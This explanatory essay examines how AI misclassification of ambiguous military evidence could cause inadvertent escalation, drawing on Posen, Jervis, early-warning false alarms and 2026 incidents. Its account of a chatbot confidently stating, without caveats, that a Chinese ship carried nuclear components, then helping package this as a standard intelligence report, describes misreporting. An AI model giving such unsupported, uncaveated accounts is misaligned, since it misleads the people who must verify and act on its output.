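# How AI misclassification of ambiguous adversary actions could cause inadvertent escalation

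## What inadvertent escalation is and where a classifier enters

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. A state may escalate by using a weapon it had held back, bombing a city it had spared, or carrying the fighting into a neutral country. Governments often do this on purpose, but they also do it without meaning to. Strategists have worried about unintended escalation since the Cold War, mostly because a conventional war between nuclear powers could become a nuclear one that neither government wanted.

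Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to classify evidence of what a rival is doing. That evidence is usually ambiguous. A missile on its launcher may carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an intruder in a power company's network may be a spy or a saboteur. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, trace much of the demand for such software to commanders at the operational level of war, between single battles and national strategy, who must combine a lot of information quickly before making life-and-death decisions. When the software is wrong, a person or a weapon may act on the error, and the rival then has to interpret an action that it can see no reason for.

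### Deliberate, inadvertent, accidental

Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that an act crosses a line and goes ahead, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not intend or expect to cross a line that matters to the other side. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Escalation is accidental when it results from an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

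Threats of punishment can discourage deliberate escalation, but they do little against inadvertent escalation because they cannot deter a government from a choice it does not know it is making. Knowing the other side's red lines would help, but they are hard to learn. In 1950 Beijing tried to signal that it would enter the Korean War if UN forces kept moving north, but the signal was too subtle, and Beijing did not realise that Washington had not understood it. Historians long assumed that China's red line was the Yalu river, on its border, but later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

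Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, gave the idea its standard form in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), which considered a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet bloc. NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic, and its commanders could see both as ordinary conventional operations. But each lost radar would make it harder for Moscow to detect a nuclear attack, and each lost submarine would reduce the force it counted on to survive such an attack and retaliate. Soviet leaders might conclude that an American first strike would soon leave them helpless, and use nuclear weapons while they still could. Such pressures drive leaders toward "decisions they neither intend nor wish to make". *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) treats them as a natural part of conventional fighting on land, at sea and in the air, which can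 arise without a mindless accident or a desire for nuclear war. Strategists now use the word entanglement for the underlying condition, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces, sensors or command systems.

In Posen's war, NATO knows what it is bombing but misjudges what the bombing means to Moscow. A faulty machine report adds a factual mistake, which makes the escalation harder to categorize. Suppose software falsely reports incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation. The president deliberately ordered the strike, as in inadvertent escalation, but the events began with a malfunction, as in accidental escalation. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, writes that nuclear use that starts from a false alarm can "muddy intentionality lines". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University,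 offers a usable distinction. It calls escalation inadvertent when an AI system feeds bad information into people's decisions, and accidental when military operations set off cascading failures in AI systems.

The usage here is close to that. If a person orders a strike because of a false report, the escalation is inadvertent, because the person meant to strike but did not mean to escalate. If a weapon fires because of a false report without an order, the escalation is accidental. One incident can involve both. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, has used "inadvertent" more widely, for wars that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values, but that sense would include many wars that governments chose knowingly.

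### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) helps explain why a state would read an ambiguous act as hostile. It starts from states that would all be content with the status quo. Each still has to protect itself, and many of the ways to do so make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a British navy large enough to protect the country's own shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain's intentions.

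The dilemma is most severe when two conditions hold. Offence and defence look alike, so others cannot tell a peaceful state from an aggressive one by the weapons it buys. Attacking is also more advantageous than waiting, so even a state with no ambitions has a reason to move first. Jervis calls this combination "doubly dangerous" and thinks Europe before 1914 came close to it. He concedes that the fit is imperfect, since the theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through a series of earlier crises without war.

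The time a state has to respond matters as much as weaponry. Jervis writes that states that can absorb a blow "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor to show itself plainly. Austria had strong powers all around it, so it had to react to disturbances that Britain ignored. Jervis also gives the example of a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. He allows that racism may be at work when officers shoot in such situations, but says the fear of waiting too long can account for many of the shootings.

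Jervis was fairly hopeful about nuclear weapons. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither gains by going first and neither has to hurry. This requires the retaliatory forces to be safe, and he noted that the United States would find it difficult, though possible, to build anti-submarine forces that protected its shipping without also endangering the submarines that carried Soviet missiles. Four years later Posen built much of his argument on that problem.

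### One act, two opposite remedies

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses "misperception" to include inaccurate inferences about others, miscalculated consequences, and misjudgements of how others will react to one's own policies. States have gone to war after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it, and two models of how wars begin correspond to these errors.

In the spiral model, threats confirm a frightened rival's fears. It arms or mobilises, and the state that made the threats takes this as proof of bad intent and threatens more. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as a conflict process that feeds itself, and criticises Jervis for never spelling out its elements. Jervis did give an example of the thinking behind one. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt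 threatened by it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt.

In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor that doubts others will fight, so restraint encourages it and only a credible threat will stop it. The standard example of misjudging such a rival is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders thought that fear and grievance had helped cause the First World War. They treated Hitler as if his complaints were limited and legitimate, and pursued a policy well suited to a less aggressive Germany than the one they faced.

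Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the two models "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a government picks a policy because it wrongly believes the policy will make the other side comply. The models differ on which policy that is, and the notes add that often one policy works while the other makes things worse.

During a crisis, a rival state might move its mobile missile launchers from their garrison into the forest. An adviser who holds the spiral model would see a government afraid of losing its missiles, and would recommend keeping the bombers on the ground and sending a reassuring message. An adviser who holds the deterrence model would see preparation for a strike, or a test of nerve, and would recommend a higher alert. Either recommendation can be disastrous if the adviser has misjudged the rival. The rival's response may not show which adviser was right. If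 the higher alert leads it to disperse more launchers, the first adviser will say that the alert frightened it, and the second will say that it was planning to attack all along.

### What a classifier does

The two advisers might also use a classifier, a system that assigns an observation to one of a set of categories. People choose the categories beforehand. For the launchers, they might be "exercise" and "dispersal for war". The system learns from past examples that people have labelled, and for each new image it produces a score, usually between zero and one, for how well the image fits a category. Its operators set a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

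A classifier can report a threat that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Better sensors or better training can reduce both errors, but moving a given classifier's threshold only trades one for the other. A lower threshold misses fewer real dispersals but raises more false alarms over exercises. The choice of threshold is therefore a political judgement, whoever makes it. A government that fears surprise attack will want a lower threshold than one that fears an escalatory spiral. Jervis wrote that where wars are frequent, leaders' "perceptual thresholds" adjust and they become quick to take ambiguous evidence for aggression. In a classifier, the equivalent threshold is a setting that an engineer may have fixed years before the crisis.

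How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on the base rate, which is how common a category is before anyone looks at the particular case. Suppose a classifier catches 99 of every 100 real dispersals and wrongly flags one exercise in every 100. In quiet years, perhaps one of every 10,000 departures from the garrison is a real dispersal. The classifier will almost certainly flag it, along with about a hundred exercises, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine even though the classifier can fairly be called 99 per cent accurate. Now suppose that war is close and one departure in ten is real. Of a thousand departures, the same software, working from the same kind of pictures, flags 99 real dispersals and nine exercises, so eleven alarms in twelve are genuine. Two leaders who disagree about how near war is can therefore look at the same alarm, reason correctly, and reach opposite conclusions,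 because the classifier has not resolved their disagreement about the rival, where they most needed help.

A classifier is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred cases a score of 0.9, about ninety of them should belong to the category. Checking this takes many cases, and wars between major powers provide almost none. Jervis made the same point about statesmen. If someone judges an event 90 percent likely and it doesn't happen, that one failure does not show the judgement was wrong.

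Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. A crisis almost inevitably causes it, because units leave at odd hours, take unfamiliar roads, switch off their radios and put out decoys. The base rate also changes, which makes the classifier less well calibrated even if each launcher looks exactly as it did before. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, describe modern machine learning as powerful in many ways and "profoundly fragile" in others. One partial safeguard is abstention, where the classifier passes a case to a person instead of choosing a category. It is useful if the person has time and some other source of evidence.

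The categories themselves are also flawed, and greater accuracy would not fix them. "Dispersal for war" covers both a state that is preparing to fire and a state that is hiding its missiles because it expects to be attacked. The spiral and deterrence models differ on whether such a state is acting from aggression or fear.

### From the sensor to the rival

A classifier's error causes harm only through what happens as a result. Breaking each case into the same six steps makes it easier to see where harm can arise and where someone might have stopped it.

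1. **Sense.** A radar, satellite, network monitor or human observer picks something up.
2. **Classify.** Software, or a person using it, assigns the observation to a category.
3. **Report.** The result travels to whoever can act on it, often without its score or its caveats.
4. **Decide.** A person, or a rule that someone wrote in advance, chooses a response.
5. **Act.** Forces fire, intercept, raise their alert, retaliate in a network, or hold still.
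6. **Rival interprets.** The other side observes the act and works out what it means, usually with no knowledge of the error behind it.

Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical scenario that goes through the steps twice. A missile-defence system's image-processing software mistakes glare for a series of missile launches, and the system fires interceptors. China's early-warning radar detects the interceptors as they climb, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. In the first pass, the system acts almost as soon as it classifies, because nobody has to approve the launch. The interceptor launch is accidental because nobody ordered it. The Chinese strike is inadvertent because commanders ordered it in the sincere belief that the other side had attacked first. The scenario also shows how the security dilemma could play out within minutes, since a defensive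 interceptor can look much like an attacking missile on radar. It is weak evidence, however, because it assumes that both sides trust a first report they have every reason to check. Only incidents and experiments can show whether crews and commanders really behave that way.

The reporting step is easy to overlook and probably does more harm than it appears to. An analyst may see a score of 0.7 beside a blurred image, but two offices later a briefing may state the same finding as fact. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, then affects people who never saw the image.

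### What, doing what, and why

People ask a classifier three different kinds of question, and they are far from equally hard.

A classifier may be used to identify an object, for example to tell a missile launcher from a timber lorry or an airliner from a fighter. The object's identity is a fact that somebody can often establish later from a better photograph or an inspection, so engineers can get correct labels to train on and can count mistakes. But a sensor can't detect everything about an object. A satellite camera captures only the outside of a missile, so if the nuclear and conventional versions look the same, no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell them apart from the picture. Strategists call this warhead ambiguity.

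A classifier may have to judge whether a launcher is on exercise, moving to a repair depot, or taking up a firing position. These activities leave traces over hours or days that a classifier can learn from, but the same movement can be part of several activities, and a competent opponent will disguise one activity as another.

Leaders care about what a rival intends, but there may be no right answer on which to train a classifier. Jervis points out that a state's intentions can be impossible to establish "even after the fact and with all the relevant records open". Before 1914, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, argued over what Germany wanted, and Jervis judged in 1988 that historians still could not say whether the view that guided British policy was correct. Sometimes there is no intention for a classifier to detect, because governments often do not know how they will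 respond to an event until it happens.

CSET accordingly advises militaries to use AI for narrow questions that suit it and to leave the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people. The advice makes sense because others can question the person who made a judgement of intent, whereas a score for "hostile intent" looks more like a measurement than the training data can justify. This holds even though people are not good at judging intent either. Jervis notes that before the Second World War the appeasers misread Hitler completely, their opponents failed to see that nothing short of war would stop him, and Hitler himself doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight.

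Keeping the questions apart is harder in practice than the advice suggests, because people slide from one to the next without noticing. The label "Mobile launcher, confidence 0.94" describes an object, but someone who already believes the rival is aggressive will read it as a statement about intent. Jervis observes that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives and seldom ask whether they misread its situation. The misreading of the launchers can therefore start from a correct label.

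### Johnson's hypothesis

James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues that AI and the digital systems around it open new routes to inadvertent escalation between nuclear powers. He thinks digital technology aggravates each of the three causes Posen identified, which are the security dilemma, offensive military doctrine, and the fog of war (the confusion that surrounds any fighting).

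Johnson's point about doctrine is the closest to Posen's. Software that helps conventional forces find submarines and mobile launchers lets them threaten nuclear weapons that used to be safe. A state may then mistake a limited conventional campaign for the start of an attempt to disarm it, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. This could happen even if the software doesn't work, because a rival acts on what it believes the software can do. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures.

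In the fog of war, Johnson expects a flood of data, much of it unreliable, to push leaders towards mental shortcuts, and false reports to spread faster than anyone can check them. He expects the security dilemma's cycle of action and reaction to speed up, leaving less time to back down. He also suggests that rivals have no shared sense of how cyber operations, drones or attacks on satellites rank in seriousness. Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder, and Johnson thinks AI adds rungs that one side can step on without knowing that the other side counts them as escalation.

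His argument is about mechanisms, and the examples he uses to support it are open to dispute. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he says that disinformation after a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir in 2019 inflamed Indian opinion and led to military retaliation against Pakistan. He does not separate the effect of the false posts from the effect of the attack itself, which might well have brought retaliation without them. He acknowledges that the use of such information operations in a nuclear crisis remains "empirically untested". He also writes that better software in early-warning systems might prevent false positives and could help Beijing tell nuclear from conventional weapons in an incoming attack. Warhead ambiguity limits the second benefit, because software can tell the weapons apart only if sensors can detect some difference between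 them.

A more basic objection is that truly inadvertent wars are rare. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* makes this argument, granting that incidents can escalate a crisis but finding few historical examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair caution against treating every near miss as a near war, but it has less bearing on misclassification, because a leader who orders retaliation for an attack that never took place has still formally authorised the war. The rarity of unauthorised wars is therefore weak evidence about how often leaders have come close to authorising one by mistake. Finding that out requires following actual false reports along the chain to see how far each of them got.

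## The Chinese ship wrongly reported to carry nuclear components, 2026

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air before the operation was stopped. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials checked the report more closely and found that its claim about the cargo came from an AI chatbot and was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

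### What CNN's sources said

CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said that military planes were already flying, according to the passages of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from a single person.

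*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the report came about. An analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and identified the cargo as nuclear components. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the format that intelligence reports normally take.

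CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Nor could it find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The ship's destination is also unknown, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has published the analyst's question to the chatbot or explained why officials re-examined a report they had already begun to act on.

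The most important unknown is what the ship was carrying. If the manifest listed pumps and valves that would suit a chemical works or a uranium enrichment plant equally well, the evidence was ambiguous, and a human expert might have gone wrong over it too. That would be the kind of misclassification that could happen with a launcher in a forest. If the manifest listed furniture, the chatbot made up the nuclear connection. Nobody outside the government can tell which it was, so the episode cannot count as a clear case of a machine misreading an ambiguous act. Even "entirely false" could mean either that officials learned what was in the hold or only that they found the underlying intelligence did not support the claim.

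Retellings have confused the story further. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within hours of CNN's article, says the special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. According to CNN, the analyst put the report together and other officials found the problem.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the matter. The three are senior Democrats on the committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, but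 as members of the minority party they could only request an inquiry, not compel one. Their letter is weak corroboration because they cited a public report as their source and wrote only of "potential AI-hallucination".

### How a guess became a report

No sensor had scanned the cargo. The analyst was working from intelligence about the ship's manifest, which a smuggler can falsify or a clerk can get wrong. The evidence was therefore at least two steps removed from the cargo before any software processed it.

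The chatbot then acted as a classifier, but without a score or a threshold. A chatbot's text reads about as smoothly when it has no evidence as when the evidence is strong. An analyst can ask how sure it is, but the answer is also generated text and may not be calibrated. The chatbot could also have declined to answer, which would have been the equivalent of abstention. None of CNN's sources mentions any doubt in its response.

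Everyone should have been cautious, because very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most alarms of this sort will be false. A ship near Iran, during a war in which Iran's nuclear programme was a major concern, was arguably more likely than most to be carrying them. That was a good reason to look into the ship, but the check was still necessary because the same wartime expectations make an unsupported answer sound plausible.

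Most of the damage came in the second use of AI, which put the finding into the format of a standard report. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, analysts are supposed to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, and separate the underlying information from their own judgements. Readers of a report in the usual format expect someone to have done this. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Recipients could not see that the key sentence came from a chatbot, which of its inputs was secret and which was public, or whether either mentioned anything nuclear.

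People lose caveats too, but when they leave a score out of a briefing, someone upstream still has it, and a suspicious reader can ask for it. In this case there may never have been a caveat to recover. The report's format also used to be some evidence that someone had thought hard about the contents, because producing it took a trained person time and someone else usually reviewed it. Once software can produce the format in seconds, a tidy report is no longer evidence of that. Whether a supervisor reviewed this report is not public.

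The commanders who received the report treated it as accurate and began to prepare an interdiction, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. This is a little different from the automation bias that researchers have studied in aircrews and air-defence operators. If the commanders did not know that AI was involved, they were deferring to a colleague, and any automation bias was the analyst's. Warning officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped, since nothing in the report indicated that AI had been used.

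The operation was stopped after officials went back to the intelligence behind the report and found that it did not support the conclusion. They caught the error just before the boarding, and one success does not show how often such checks work. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, and that the military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Journalists are less likely to learn that an error came from AI if nobody catches it.

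### A military in a hurry

The episode came a few months after Hegseth issued an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, meant to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Schuler lists among its aims AI support for decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and a project to turn intelligence into military capability faster. The memo announcing the strategy, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, also promised to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models at every level of classification. The Pentagon's older principles, which require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, still applied. But each organisation chose its own tools and safety procedures, and there was no single standard for verifying what AI produced.

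The evidence does not show that the strategy caused the false report, since nobody has said that the analyst's chatbot came from the new programme. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports that American agencies had already been using the technology since about 2019 and knew it well enough to think of it as a "crazy, drunk friend". The strategy more likely increased the number of people who can ask a chatbot about classified material, including people who have not learned to distrust it.

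Amir Husain, who has co-written a book on AI in warfare, told Fortune (2026) that the US military was using AI in the Iran war to shorten the cycle in which it observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Verification is the part of that cycle that an officer can skip without any immediate sign that something is missing.

### The *Yinhe*, 1993

The United States had pursued a Chinese ship over a false report of its cargo once before, though software played no part in that error. In July 1993 American intelligence agencies believed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship on its way to the Gulf, was carrying two ingredients of chemical weapons, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. China denied the accusation. American warships and aircraft shadowed the *Yinhe*, and under American pressure the states of the region refused to let it dock, so it waited at sea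 for about three weeks. The governments eventually agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi inspectors, with American experts present, found neither chemical. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had turned out to be wrong.

People can make this mistake without AI, even when several sources appear to agree. The *Yinhe* also shows why the mistake is hard to correct. Opening a container would show whether it holds thiodiglycol, but the owner has to let someone open it. At sea, the quickest way to check the cargo without consent is to send armed people on board, and a careful government would want to verify the report before ordering that. A denial does not help much either, because a government will deny smuggling whether or not it is doing it. Officials in 1993 who were sure of their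 intelligence had little reason to change their minds when Beijing protested.

The clearest difference between the two cases is time. The *Yinhe* dispute lasted about six weeks because the Americans confronted Beijing and then had to negotiate. In The Maritime Executive's account of 2026, commanders go from the report to the boarding party with no such stage, though no timeline of the episode is public. AI may have made the report quicker to write, but it did not remove the diplomacy. A country at war, afraid that nuclear parts were about to reach its enemy, would have had reasons to skip negotiation anyway. AI most plausibly sped up the work by letting one analyst produce more finished-looking reports than an unchanged number of reviewers can read closely.

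An agency can ask a human source who was wrong where the story came from, whereas a chatbot asked the same question twice may give two different answers, and its explanation of the first may be as unreliable as the answer itself. But software can keep a complete record of its inputs and outputs, which no informant does. In 2026 officials traced the error to the chatbot before the boarding, while in 1993 only a search of the ship showed that the intelligence was wrong. The officials in 2026 might have traced the error before the aircraft took off if the report had stated on its first page that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

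### A stale record at Minab

The senators also wanted inspectors to examine a second event from the same war, in which the error had a different source. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the fighting, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports at least 175 deaths, most of them children, though other counts are somewhat lower. The school building had once been part of a military base. US Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that American intelligence maps had not been updated to show its conversion to civilian use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

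Suspicion immediately fell on AI after the Iran school strike. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that targeting software had produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first day of the campaign and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the opposite view, from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, an early effort to use AI for targeting, also blames people. According to The Decoder, he said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the military let targeting wither as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. The Arms Control Association calls AI's role unclear.

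The two camps largely agree that somebody failed to update a record, and that the record would have misled even a planner using a paper map. They disagree about whether software counts as a cause when it generates targets faster than people can check them. AI does not seem to have created the error at Minab, but it may well have lowered the chance that anyone would notice it. How much depends on whether a person checked this target. Lawmakers had asked, but were still waiting for an official answer at the time of the Military Times report.

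Officials exposed the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship by checking the underlying intelligence. The same check might have failed at Minab, where the underlying record was itself wrong and an officer who consulted it would have found support for the strike. Only newer or separate information could have helped. Some may have existed, since The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

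### How near was a war?

Headlines have continued to claim that the false report almost started a war. Biddle (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, arguing in The Intercept that this use of AI could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive is more cautious, saying that boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but could have led to a wider conflict only "in the wrong circumstances". It describes the actual harm as a misuse of resources, because the error was discovered in time.

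The American military came very close to boarding the ship, but several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to war. Someone might have been killed on deck, or a Chinese warship might have come to the ship's aid; China has kept naval escorts in the Gulf of Aden since 2008. Beijing would then have had to choose force over protesting, detaining an American vessel or cutting off talks. Washington would have had to reply in kind, although by then its boarding party would have searched the ship and found no nuclear components. Even after that, leaders on both sides would have had chances to stop before anyone considered nuclear weapons.

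History suggests that these steps do not follow easily. The *Yinhe* affair caused no casualties, though it left a lasting grievance in China. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeters had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show the embassy at its true address. Three Chinese citizens died and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two governments settled the matter with an apology and compensation. Late in 2025 American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean without fighting, removed Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile programme, and let the ship go. This account comes from *The Wall Street Journal* by way of a newsletter, *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), and does not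 make the ship's nationality clear.

These precedents are only partly reassuring, because China was much weaker in 1993 and 1999 and had few ways to hit back. It has more now, and the United States was already fighting nearby in 2026, with its forces on alert and little attention to spare. A boarding would probably have ended in a bitter quarrel, with a small chance of shooting and a much smaller chance of war. Even that chance of war between nuclear powers would have been a serious risk to take because of a mistaken report about cargo.

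The false report would also have led each government to misread the other. On the high seas, foreign forces may normally board a merchant ship without its flag state's consent only in a few cases, such as piracy, though states at war claim a wider right to search neutral ships for contraband. American officials who believed the report would have expected China to be embarrassed at being caught and anxious to keep the matter quiet. Chinese officials, if they knew the cargo was innocent, would have looked for another explanation of why armed Americans had seized one of their ships, and harassment of Chinese trade would have been an obvious one. They would have protested loudly, and the Americans would have taken the protest as a sign of guilt, at least until they had searched the hold.

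## False alarms in missile early warning

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread the intelligence. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack may have only minutes, and their warning systems have produced false alarms from the start. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of such a report. The alarms of 1979 to 1995 are some of the best evidence of how crews and commanders behave when a machine reports an attack, because at first the people on duty could not be sure the report was false.

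### From launch to decision

A ballistic missile's motor burns for the first few minutes of flight, and satellites can detect its infrared light. Ground radars detect the missile itself, but only after it has climbed above their horizon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes a two-step process in which radars check what the satellites report. A bright cloud can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it is unlikely to produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. Engineers call this arrangement dual phenomenology, meaning two sensors that rely on different physics.

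An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take far less. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), Cold War satellites gave Washington 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, up from about 15 with early radars. In that time, officers must judge whether the signal is genuine, find the president, explain the choices, and leave launch crews time to carry out any order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president had three to seven minutes to decide. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research body, says that Russian hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have cut the time for verifying an alert to its shortest since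 the Cold War.

Leaders hurry because, by the time warheads land and confirm that an attack is real, they may have lost their land-based missiles and many of their command posts. Under a policy of launch under attack, a country fires before the warheads arrive. According to the Archive, this option entered American war plans in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought it weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Missile submarines at sea would survive even if the president waited, and Jervis hoped that secure forces of this kind would mean neither side needed to rush.

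### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1980 four American command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, analysed most of the sensor data inside a mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. When data looked threatening or odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and allowed initial steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

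According to the official count given by Hart and Goldwater, officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, on matters such as natural sources of infrared light and changes to the sensors, and 78 more to evaluate a possible threat to North America. In the first six months of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate a possible threat. Officers were therefore considering a possible attack nearly twice a week. Only four episodes in the two years led to a threat assessment conference, and no episode had ever led to a missile attack conference.

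On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast mistook an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined a call about the warning at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence". According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained.

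Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at several command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its computers, and it had somehow reached the live display. The press reported at the time that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Forden repeats this in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, but the National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

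During the 9 November alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They formally judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The memoirs of Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, contain a more frightening version, in which Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates may have been describing a different alarm, because Forden puts the 9 November one shortly before nine in the morning, and the six minutes in Brown's account leave little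 time for three calls.

After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that top American leaders had not known about it at the time. Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond with a Soviet alert. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

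In March 1980, sensors correctly detected four Soviet submarine missiles launched from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The warning system still raised a false alarm because one missile's destination was uncertain. The system projected that the missile could land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

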